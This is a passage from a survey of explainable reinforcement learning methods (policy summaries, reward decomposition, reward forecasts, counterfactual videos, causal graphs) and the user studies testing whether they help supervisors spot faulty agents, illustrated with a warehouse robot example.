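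Their approach differs from others in how they expect people to use the states. The overseer compares the agent's critical states with a mental list of situations that ought to be critical, and looks for three kinds of error. The agent may take the wrong action in a critical state, treat a harmless state as critical, or fail to treat a dangerous state as critical. The faulty copy makes the last of these errors, so its fault appears in the agent's list only as a missing state.

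People were bad at noticing when a critical state was missing. In the first study, 72 people judged agents that play Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Five groups saw sets of states that the researchers had built by hand, each with at most one error. A sixth group learned only that the agent won 95% of its games. A wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced people's trust, their willingness to use the agent and their sense that it could manage without help. A missing critical state had no significant effect on any of these ratings. People who saw a set with a missing state tended to take control more often in critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With about a dozen people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

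Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Warehouse supervisors might be more suspicious, but they would also have more situations to remember, so a written checklist of those the robot must treat as critical would be safer than memory.

The second study, with 60 people, used real trained policies for a car on a simulated highway. The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 time steps, sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled. This task is closer to fault detection than the Pac-Man task, because the two policies' average performance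 was nearly the same.

People who had seen critical states said they would take control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. People who had watched a minute of driving or seen random states did not make this distinction. However, those who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the others to take control in critical situations, whichever policy was driving. For someone supervising only the worse car, this reduced caution could outweigh the benefit of being able to tell the policies apart.

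### Rare, uncertain, good and bad moments

A summary can also select clips by criteria other than importance. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look through an agent's history for several kinds of moment:

- **Frequent and infrequent situations** are the states that the agent visited most and least often.
- **Certain and uncertain situations** are those in which it nearly always took the same action, and those in which it took many different ones.
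- **Maxima and minima** are states that the agent values at least as highly as, or no more highly than, every state that can follow.
- **Sequences** show the agent's most likely route from a minimum to a maximum, such as from a dangerous road to safety.

Frequency is the most promising of these for the faulty copy. If workers seldom come near crossings, those encounters will be among the robot's least frequent situations, whatever its Q-values are. Certainty is based on action counts, so it doesn't need Q-values either. But a warehouse has many rare situations, most of them harmless, and a handful of clips can't show them all.

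Sequeira and Gervasio tested 11 combinations of these elements using Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps from log to log across a river to reach the lily pads. They recruited 82 people and analyzed the answers of 77. Each person saw six kinds of summary, most made up of four five-second clips. Participants believed they were watching human players and judged where each player spent time, where it needed practice and how good it was overall.

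One of the three agents played well. Another could see cars from too far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The third had a badly set reward. It lost 10,000 points for drowning, while the others lost 200, and it earned 5,000 for reaching a lily pad. It never jumped onto a log and never got past the first level.

No kind of summary gave an accurate picture of all three agents. Clips of only good moments misrepresented the overcautious agent. Clips of only minima or uncertain situations made people underrate the best player, and clips of minima or infrequent situations could make all three seem to fail about equally. Summaries that paired opposites, such as half frequent and half infrequent situations, generally worked better. So a supervisor who wants to find faults might start with rare situations, but should also see ordinary ones before judging how well the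 robot works overall.

More variety did not always help. Summaries with one clip of each of the six kinds produced poor judgments and the lowest confidence. Half of those clips showed the agent in rare, uncertain or unfavorable moments but were not labeled as such. Sequeira and Gervasio propose adding a short description of what each clip is meant to show, which seems sensible for any summary that mixes kinds of clip. A single continuous sequence from a minimum to a maximum produced the highest confidence and fairly accurate rankings of the agents.

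The summaries worked poorly for the agent with the faulty reward, which is the most relevant to oversight. Participants thought it needed about equal practice in every area, when its real problem was the river. The scoring for this question was also flawed. It based the right answer on the number of deaths in each area, and this agent had no deaths in the river because it never went in, so a participant who correctly answered "the river" would have lost marks.

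### Choosing clips for a particular viewer

All these methods rate moments without accounting for what the viewer will conclude from them. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) assume a rule for how people generalize from examples, then search for the examples that would let someone following that rule predict the agent's other actions most accurately.

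They tried two such rules. Under imitation, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. A viewer who saw the robot wait for a worker at one crossing expects it to wait for a worker at the next. Under reward inference, the viewer first infers the agent's goals and then predicts what it would do to achieve them. A viewer who saw the robot take a long detour around a worker concludes that it puts safety ahead of speed, and so will probably slow down in a crowded loading bay too. Simulated viewers of both kinds usually predicted best from examples chosen for their own rule, and their accuracy often fell sharply with examples chosen for a different rule.

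Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people on two tasks. In one, an agent chose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients, but the disease and drugs had invented names. In the other, an agent moved around a grid of colored tiles, each color worth a different reward. Participants studied a summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations.

| Task | Examples chosen for imitation | Examples chosen for reward inference | Blind guessing |
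|---|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% correct |
| Colored grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% correct |

In the drug task, 78% of participants described a form of imitation, such as matching a patient's test results to the closest example. Only one person described reward inference. The examples chosen for imitation worked significantly better, as the simulations predicted.

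In the grid task, the choice of examples made no difference, but accuracy varied with how people reasoned. Those who described reward inference got 66% right, against 27% for those who described imitation. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile color mattered. This suggests that teaching people how to read a summary might help more than refining the choice of clips. The study doesn't establish that, since people who inferred the reward may simply have been better at the task.

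Even with the better summaries, people answered more than half of the questions wrong. The simulated viewers scored between 67% and 100% on the same questions when their examples matched their rule. A summary that works for a simulated viewer may therefore work much worse for a person.

Viewer models could also miss the faulty copy, but for a different reason from HIGHLIGHTS. A simulated viewer who has seen the copy drive straight through open aisles may correctly predict that it will drive straight through a crossing as well, so the method would not select a clip of the crossing. A human supervisor would wrongly expect the robot to stop for people. To select the right clip, the model must include people's prior expectations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, 2025) chooses demonstrations with a Bayesian model, which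 starts from prior beliefs and updates them with each example. Such a model could include the belief that robots stop for people, if its designers thought to add it.

### Summaries in words

People who watch clips of an agent have to work out the pattern in its behavior themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) use a language model to do this. They record 50 episodes of an agent's behavior, and a simple program turns each observation and action into a sentence, such as "move forward". GPT-4-turbo then writes a summary from the whole record and a description of the task. Because its summaries vary, they generate ten, measure how similar the summaries are in meaning and choose one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

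The agents moved around small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. The summaries described some real weaknesses. For example, one agent was good at avoiding moving obstacles but sometimes made unnecessary turns when the obstacles were close together.

To check accuracy, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, three per agent, watched about two minutes of video of each agent they were assigned and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points. The students then judged the model's remaining points, and its overall precision was 82%, with half credit for partial matches. That could mean nearly one claim in five was wrong, or more than one in three was only partly right. One summary included the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", and none of the students agreed. Some rejected claims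 may have been true, since the students had seen far less of the agents' behavior than the model had.

A study with 192 people compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Of the participants, 75.5% preferred the text, and it got higher ratings on every question. Participants then had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any agent. But they were significantly more confident with the text for one agent, which could see only a short distance. The task was a fairly easy test of understanding, since one of the agents acted at random.

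The language model had seen only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave for the agent's behavior was a guess. Yet some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, and one believed it had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". The accuracy scores don't capture this risk of mistaking guesses for facts. A supervisor who reads that the robot "waits in order to protect workers" should treat this as a hypothesis to test, for example by repainting the line at the crossing.

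Text summaries have a clear advantage for finding faults because they don't depend on the agent's Q-values. One sentence stating that the copy drives through crossings without slowing down for workers would expose the fault. But the recorded episodes must include workers at crossings, and the program that describes the episodes to the language model must mention them. If it reports only shelves and walls, the language model has no information that anyone was there.

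The group's extended version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), also covers Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. One episode of Crafter can be too long for the language model to read at once, so the system splits the record into parts, summarizes each part and then summarizes the summaries. Both versions used GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, and newer models may well make fewer errors. But the system is designed to describe recurring patterns and leave out isolated actions. If the robot drove past a worker once in 50 shifts, any round of summarizing could omit that event, and a better model used for the same purpose might be just as likely to omit it.

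## Finding out what the agent is pursuing

A supervisor who watches clips of the robot waiting at crossings still has to guess why it waits, and reading the reward function may not explain it either. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a Pac-Man agent that earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. The agent still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many. What an agent pursues depends on how much of each reward it expects to collect, and an ordinary Q-value combines these expectations into one number.

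### Splitting the reward into named parts

Most reward functions are sums. The warehouse robot's reward, for example, might have a delivery part and a safety part. In reward decomposition, designers pass these parts to the agent separately, and the agent learns one Q-function for each. Q꜀(s, a) is the part of the Q-value that comes from rewards of type c. The components add up to the ordinary Q-value:

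Q(s, a) = Σ Q꜀(s, a), summed over all components c

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. The overseer sees a bar for each component of each action. At the crossing with a worker nearby, the bars would have these values:

| | Delivery | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound robot, wait | 8.0 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| Sound robot, go straight | 9.0 | −6.0 | 3.0 |
| Faulty copy, wait | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
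| Faulty copy, go straight | 9.0 | −0.2 | 8.8 |

The two robots value deliveries equally, but the copy's safety bar for driving past a worker is close to zero. A supervisor can spot this without knowing what a normal total looks like. But someone still has to look at the bars for a crossing, and HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave the crossing out of the copy's summary.

### Why waiting wins

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare two actions by subtracting their components:

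Δ꜀(s, a₁, a₂) = Q꜀(s, a₁) − Q꜀(s, a₂)

Compared with going straight, waiting scores 1.0 lower on delivery and 5.5 higher on safety, so it is better by 4.5 overall. For the copy, going straight scores 1.0 higher on delivery and only 0.2 lower on safety, so it is better by 0.8. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a real example from the Atari game Gopher, comparing moving left with moving left and firing. Moving left was better by 0.396 on the gopher component and worse by 0.047 on the ground component.

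Two bars are easy to read, but some agents have many more. The reward for OpenAI's agent in the strategy game Dota 2 had over ten parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore pick out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and call the result a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose the robot's designers had used five components, and waiting differed from going straight as follows:

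| Component | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|
| Hitting workers | +4.2 |
| Hitting shelves | +0.9 |
| Hitting other robots | +0.4 |
| Deliveries | −0.7 |
| Battery use | −0.3 |

1. Add up the disadvantages. Here they come to 1.0.
2. Take advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. The 4.2 for workers is enough on its own.
3. Find the disadvantages that make these advantages necessary. To do this, leave out the smallest advantage chosen in step 2 and add up the rest, then take disadvantages, largest first, until they exceed that sum. Leaving out workers gives a sum of 0, so the 0.7 for deliveries is enough.

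The explanation shrinks from five bars to two, which show that waiting means losing some deliveries but avoids hitting a worker. If every component favors the chosen action, both sets are empty.

### How the agent learns each component

After each step, the agent updates every component with its own share of the reward, r꜀:

Q꜀(s, a) ← Q꜀(s, a) + α(r꜀ + γQ꜀(s′, a′) − Q꜀(s, a))

This is the usual learning rule, except that designers must choose which action a′ to assume in the new state, and that choice determines what the bars mean.

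In decomposed SARSA (the name stands for state, action, reward, state, action), a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Agents in training take some actions at random to explore, so the estimates describe a robot that sometimes moves in a random direction. The −0.5 for safety when the robot waits might come entirely from random moves that the robot will never make once trained.

A second method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), estimates each component as if the agent will always take the action that is best for that component alone. HRA would calculate the robot's delivery estimate as if the robot never waited for anyone, and its safety estimate as if it always kept its distance. The sum would include the benefits of both. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried HRA in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. The agent stopped next to the treasure and pushed against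 a wall until the episode ended. It did this because taking the treasure would end the episode, whereas its bars showed that by staying put it still expected to collect both the treasure and some gold.

Their preferred method, decomposed Q-learning, updates every component using the same action, the one with the highest total value. They proved that its estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although simple networks learned values close to the exact ones in the grid world.

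They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The reward included a penalty for crashing and several shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide training, such as points for approaching the landing pad. The agents landed safely and consistently, but the bars showed that the shaping rewards for speed and distance drove nearly all of their decisions, even close to the ground, where the crash penalty should have mattered most. Such an agent might land safely only when slowing down and approaching the pad are safe. A supervisor who watched only successful landings would have no reason to suspect this.

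### What 124 people learned from the bars

Juozapaitis and colleagues were experts examining their own agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects, some hostile and some friendly. The agent had separate reward components for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, six in all.

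Participants went through the same 14 decisions, each time predicting the tank's target and then seeing what it did. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. Because the explanation came after the prediction, each prediction tested what people had learned from earlier decisions.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions against basic facts about the agent, such as that it tries to maximize its score. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and bars did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

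The agent also had a real fault, which the researchers call "paranoia". It often predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts even when it attacked an enemy. It had learned through decomposed SARSA, and during training it sometimes attacked its own side at random. The finished agent no longer made random moves and seemed to attack friends only when it had no other choice, but its estimates still included the penalties from those random attacks.

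Eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. About half of the participants had seen bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that half is about 1 in 250. The bars probably helped people find the fault. However, about 50 other people saw the same kind of bars and didn't mention it. In a workplace, one supervisor with this tool would probably have missed the fault.

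The bars did not consistently improve prediction either. Accuracy varied enormously between decisions, and no group improved during the session. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate and people who saw neither were the most accurate. Some of those with both tried to use everything they had seen, while the others applied a simple rule, such as that the tank attacks the weakest enemy. At another decision, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. They may have needed the saliency maps to realize how much the agent's own health mattered.

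*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, identifies one situation in which bars did seem to help. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. Most people expected it to protect a friendly city from a tank, but the two groups with bars predicted best at all three decisions involving enemy tanks. This fits the list of components, which doesn't include tanks. The researchers chose these decisions after seeing the results, so the finding needs a separate test.

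People who had seen the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than people who had seen only saliency maps. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A supervisor watching several robots at once may not be able to study bars for every decision.

### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues tested something much closer to goal identification. They trained agents with different priorities and asked people which of two reward components an agent favored, or whether it favored neither. Four agents drove on a simulated highway and earned points for speeding up, changing lanes or keeping to the right-hand lane. Three others played Pac-Man. After screening, the highway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159.

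Each study had four groups. One watched short videos of important moments that HIGHLIGHTS selected, and another watched short videos of randomly sampled moments. The other two saw still images with reward bars, one group for each kind of moment.

In both studies, people who saw the bars ranked the agent's priorities significantly more accurately than people who didn't, regardless of how the researchers chose the moments. Choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS led to better rankings than choosing them at random only in Pac-Man, and only when people had no bars. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars brought no significant overall gain in either study.

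The two possible exceptions both involved agents with nearly equal priorities. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Among people who saw bars, 55% of answers about this agent were correct with HIGHLIGHTS moments and 44% with random ones, but the margins of error overlap. A Pac-Man agent slightly preferred ghosts to normal pills. With bars, 31% of people identified this preference from HIGHLIGHTS moments and 20% from random ones, but neither group did better than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. These results are too weak to show that summaries help when priorities are close.

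The test also suited the bars well, because it asked people to compare reward components and the bars showed the size of those same components under the same names. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why summaries added so little. The results show that ordinary people can read the bars, but not that they could use them to predict what an agent would do in other situations.

Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, the method that made the grid-world agent push against a wall, so the bars may have overstated the rewards that an agent would go on to collect. People should therefore not read them as forecasts. The bars did correctly show what drove each choice, because the agents chose actions by adding up the components shown.

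People's satisfaction ratings did not reflect how useful the bars were. On the highway, satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, the three groups that saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, bars or both gave average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, although people with bars were clearly more accurate than people who saw only the videos.

### Forecasting rewards step by step

Reward bars show what kind of reward an agent expects but not when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide the Q-value by time instead. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards are:

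| | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The Q-values are similar, but the drone expects one large reward in the first case and a stream of small ones in the second.

To make such forecasts, the agent's network estimates, for each action, the reward at each of the next N steps and the total reward after that. These estimates add up to the ordinary Q-value. The network learns by comparing its forecasts at successive steps. For example, the reward it forecasts for three steps ahead should match the discounted reward it forecasts for two steps ahead after the agent takes one step. For long tasks, one estimate can cover several steps, which shortens the list but makes the timing less precise.

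The researchers converted trained Atari agents instead of training new ones. In three games, the converted agents scored slightly higher than the originals. In Space Invaders, where players shoot at rows of aliens, the converted agent forecast a reward about every eight or nine steps. The first peaks in the forecast were sharp, and the later ones spread over several steps as the agent grew less certain of the timing. However, the forecasts come from the converted agent, and a similar score doesn't guarantee similar behavior. An overseer who wants to rely on the forecasts should deploy the converted agent or check that it behaves like the original.

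Overseers can also compare the forecasts for two actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the forecast for firing now peaked early and the forecast for waiting peaked later, after which the two converged. The agent evidently expected to fire soon anyway, so the choice made little difference.

A forecast by time alone doesn't show where the rewards come from. If the robot goes straight at the crossing, the forecast might be −5.5 for the next step and +8.5 for everything later, for a total of 3.0. The supervisor would see that something bad was about to happen but not what it was. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes how to split the value by both component and time step. The supervisor could then see an expected safety loss of 5.5 at the next step, with a further safety loss of 0.5 and a delivery gain of 9.0 later.

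### Four explanations of the same agents

Towers and colleagues then compared their forecasts with three other explanations in the 2025 goal-identification study. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- The first earned 1 point for every dot it ate.
- The second earned 1 point for every energy pill and every ghost.
- The third earned half a point for each time step it survived.
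- The fourth lost half a point for each time step it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

In each question, participants saw one moment of play with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gives 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

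The most successful explanation was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The forecast was a chart and short text about the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two explained only the next action, one by stating it in words and the other with a saliency map. "Confident" in the table combines the answers people marked confident or very confident.

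| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clip | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the training clips beat guessing for all four goals. Accuracy with them ranged from 40.5% for the dot-eating agent to 69.3% for the one that hunted pills and ghosts. People often confused these two, understandably, since an agent heading for an energy pill also eats dots. The results for the agent that was trying to die are more worrying, because in nearly half of the answers about it, people thought it was hunting pills and ghosts or trying to survive. An overseer who made that mistake would attribute the agent's deaths to clumsiness.

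The advantage of the reward forecasts came almost entirely from this agent. With forecasts, people identified its goal 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three goals. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from a chart with values below zero. The forecasts for the other three were all positive, so people had to tell them apart by the size and timing of the rewards. This was possible in principle, since an agent that earns half a point for every step it survives should have a forecast of steady, equal rewards, whereas one that hunts ghosts should have a forecast of occasional larger ones. Most participants didn't make that connection, and several commented that they found the task or the explanations confusing. Training might help, but the study didn't test this.

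Descriptions of the next action also seemed to work for one goal, survival, which people identified correctly 46.5% of the time. This was partly because they tended to choose survival whatever the agent's goal was. They chose it in 144 of 400 answers, including about a third of the answers about agents with other goals. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that an agent was trying to stay alive. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People apparently assumed that an agent looks at the things it wants, but the inputs that influenced the agents didn't match that assumption.

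People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the training clips. Excluding the few "very unconfident" answers, accuracy with clips rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident. With descriptions of the next action, people were confident or very confident in more than half of their answers, but only 28% of those answers were right. They also rated their understanding of these descriptions almost as highly as their understanding of the clips. Forecasts got the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, but had the second-highest accuracy. A company that chose its tools by asking supervisors what they understood would probably make the mistake of choosing next-action descriptions over forecasts.

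The study asked only four questions per explanation, which gives a rough picture of each person's ability, and it had no attention checks after the introduction. The agents sometimes played badly, which may have made their goals harder to recognize. The study also left out bars with named components, which would have been difficult to include because a bar labeled "dots" would reveal the answer.

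### What the bars leave out

Designers have to name the reward's components before the agent learns from them. An agent that has learned only from total rewards has no separate estimates to display, so designers must retrain it or train additional networks. *TalkToAgent* (2025) partly automates the naming by giving a language model the code of a reward function and a short description of the system. The model returns a version with separate, named components. Designers should check that these still add up to the original reward, which is easy to do on recorded data. Some rewards can't be fully separated. If a robot's reward is its speed multiplied by a safety score, for instance, no part of the reward belongs to speed alone.

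The choice of components also affects the explanation. Suppose the designers divided the 4.2 points for workers equally among ten zones of the warehouse. The largest single advantage of waiting would then be the 0.9 for shelves. The minimal explanation would grow to four bars, with shelves and one zone as advantages and deliveries and battery use as disadvantages. The robot's behavior and its total values would be the same, but a supervisor might conclude that it was mainly protecting shelves. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components make sense to them, which should help prevent this.

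The bars can also be wrong. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained the spacecraft with HRA, they found large positive estimates for components that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced the error to the way the training software adjusted its step size. The decomposition helped reveal the mistake, which would have been hard to notice in the total. An estimate with the right sign but the wrong size is harder to catch. If the faulty copy had estimated a safety loss of 2.0 for driving past a worker, rather than 0.2, a supervisor might well have thought that reasonable.

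*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The bars show the second network's separate estimates. Designers can use these estimates to diagnose problems in training, but the bars may not explain the agent's actions, because the network that chooses them may not have learned to act on the estimates.

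A harm that is missing from the reward has no bar. Suppose the robot tends to wait in front of a fire exit, and its reward covers only deliveries and collisions. Its bars would accurately show a sensible trade-off between speed and safety, but not that it was blocking the exit. Before looking at any bars, a supervisor should therefore list the harms that matter in the warehouse and check which of them the reward includes. To detect the others, someone has to watch where the robot goes.

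## Asking why the agent did this and not that

A supervisor who sees the warehouse robot stop at a crossing might ask why it didn't go straight. The supervisor may want to know what would have happened if it had. To find out, researchers force the agent to take the other action in a simulator and watch what follows. Or the supervisor may want to know what would have had to be different about the crossing for the robot to choose to go straight. In that case, researchers change the scene until the agent changes its action, which shows what the choice depended on.

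### Two answers for one crossing

Suppose the robot loses 50 points for each collision. Going straight past the worker would gain the sound robot about 1 point in deliveries, but its expected safety loss at the next step would be 5.5 points, which corresponds to about an 11% chance of hitting the worker. If that estimate is right, forcing the robot to go straight in 100 simulated runs will produce about 11 collisions.

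The faulty copy would hit the worker just as often, since the floor and the worker are the same, but its safety bar for going straight is only −0.2, which implies one collision in 250 runs. Simulated futures can therefore reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the copy's own estimates. A single simulated run probably wouldn't reveal it, because the copy gets across safely in 89 runs out of 100, so the supervisor needs a count over many runs as well as a video.

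For the second question, someone edits the scene and recalculates the sound robot's Q-values. Detouring scores lower than waiting in every row below.

| Change to the scene | Wait | Go straight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worker 2 meters away) | 7.5 | 3.0 | wait |
| Painted line removed | 7.5 | 3.0 | wait |
| Worker 4 meters away | 8.1 | 7.0 | wait |
| Worker 6 meters away | 8.4 | 8.8 | go straight |

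The robot would have gone straight if the worker had been 6 meters away, and the painted line makes no difference. The copy goes straight in all four scenes, so moving the worker never changes its action. This should alarm anyone who assumed that the copy avoids people.

### Showing both futures

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, put the two futures into one video. Their method, COViz, works as follows:

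1. Run the trained agent in a simulator and save the current state.
2. Force the agent to take its second-best action, then let its policy carry on for a few steps (seven in their studies).
3. Go back to the saved state and let the agent take the action it preferred.
4. Play both futures together. In their highway simulation, a red rectangle shows where the car would have been.

COViz can also pick the moments to show, keeping those with the largest gap between the agent's value estimates for the two futures' end states. The team first tried gaps between Q-values, as in HIGHLIGHTS, but at those moments the car tended to return to its original path immediately, so the two futures looked almost the same. Both rules use the agent's own estimates, so COViz could leave out the faulty copy's crossing just as HIGHLIGHTS does.

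The team trained three cars with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four moments for each car and judged which of two rewards influenced the car more. In the first study, each of the 147 participants saw one kind of explanation, and 115 remained after exclusions. In the second, each of the 50 participants saw a different kind for each car, and 49 remained.

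| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with the bars did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, while the two did not differ significantly from each other. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than guessing. That is only possible if the questions had a third answer, such as "neither", because guessing between two answers would score 50%.

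They conclude that the videos and bars complement each other, which is plausible, but the conditions differed in more than the video. As they describe it, people with bars alone saw them only for the chosen action, while people with both videos and bars saw bars for both actions. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra bars. A third group with bars for both actions and no video would have settled this.

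People's preferences again did not match their accuracy. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. One participant called the combination "too confusing". The group that saw only a video summary had the highest average satisfaction and the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

### Putting the difference into words

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets the user name the alternative they expected and gives a one-sentence answer. In the paper's example, a robot goes down around a wall when the user expected it to go up. The method answers that going up would take the robot close to some stairs, so going down "feels safer".

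To produce such sentences, they train an extra network for each source of reward alongside the agent. These influence predictors learn from the same experience as the agent but don't affect its actions. For a source c, the predictor learns

U꜀(s, a) = |r꜀| + γ max U꜀(s′, a′)

The system simulates the agent's route and the user's route, averages each predictor along both, and reports the reward sources whose averages differ. The formula looks like reward decomposition, but its values mean something different because each predictor ignores the sign of the reward and assumes that the agent will head for that source as directly as it can. A high value for stairs therefore means that the robot could soon fall down them, not that it is likely to. A warehouse robot passing a worker in the next lane would get a high danger value even if it never left its own lane.

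The team tested the sentences on 81 people. An agent in a small grid world had to reach a green square by going up or down around obstacles, and participants predicted which way it would go. Some colored shapes were dangerous, but nobody said which. After each prediction, participants saw the right answer and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. The software assigned the dangerous color so that everyone's first prediction was wrong, and only the second and third counted. The share of people who got both right was

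- 86% with experiential explanations;
- 67% with the average Q-value of each route;
- 63% with a heatmap of the agent's values;
- 55% with no explanation.

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. With about 20 people in each group, only the difference between the first and last groups was significant. The experiential sentences also named the dangerous objects, for example "dangerous blue obstacles", which was what people needed to know for the next prediction. This taught them something useful, but both the rule and the world were simple. Participants who got heatmaps or Q-values seldom used them to explain their predictions, and relied instead on what the agent had done before.

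The sentences may also misstate the agent's reasons. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors to forecast the agent's actions, the forecasts matched 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time where the influences were strongest. The team later built 15 predictors for an agent in the survival game Crafter, but reported only computational checks and no test of people's predictions.

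### Answering from a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) answers "why" and "why not" questions with a diagram of causes and effects. Designers draw arrows between variables that affect each other and label each arrow with an action. The diagram for an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II had four actions and nine variables. One chain of arrows led from supply depots through the agent's own units to destroyed enemy units and buildings. The system then learns from the agent's experience how strongly each action changes each variable.

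Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The system follows the arrows from each action to the reward and estimates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In the paper's example, the agent had one depot and would have needed three for barracks to be the better choice. The system reports only this difference and the final goal. The resulting explanation is that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because it aims to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

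The researchers divided 120 people equally among four groups. Each person watched five short clips and could ask questions about them, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16. People with causal explanations averaged 10.90, and people who saw only the video averaged 8.53. Counting only correct answers, the figures were about 68% and 53%. The causal group also outscored a group that learned only which variables an action was likely to increase (8.97). The group with a more detailed version of the causal graph averaged 10.20, not significantly better than the video-only group. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

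These results are better than most explanations in this field have achieved for next-action prediction. However, the graph describes how the game responds to actions, not how the agent's network chooses between them. If the warehouse robot had learned to stop at the painted line and ignore people, a causal graph would still explain that it waited to avoid a collision. Designers would have no reason to draw an arrow from the line, since paint doesn't cause collisions. Madumal and colleagues also list having to supply the graph by hand as a weakness. Their method handled continuous actions poorly, predicting a simulated walking robot's actions with only 57% accuracy, compared with up to 95% for the StarCraft agent's.

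### Generating a scene that changes the action

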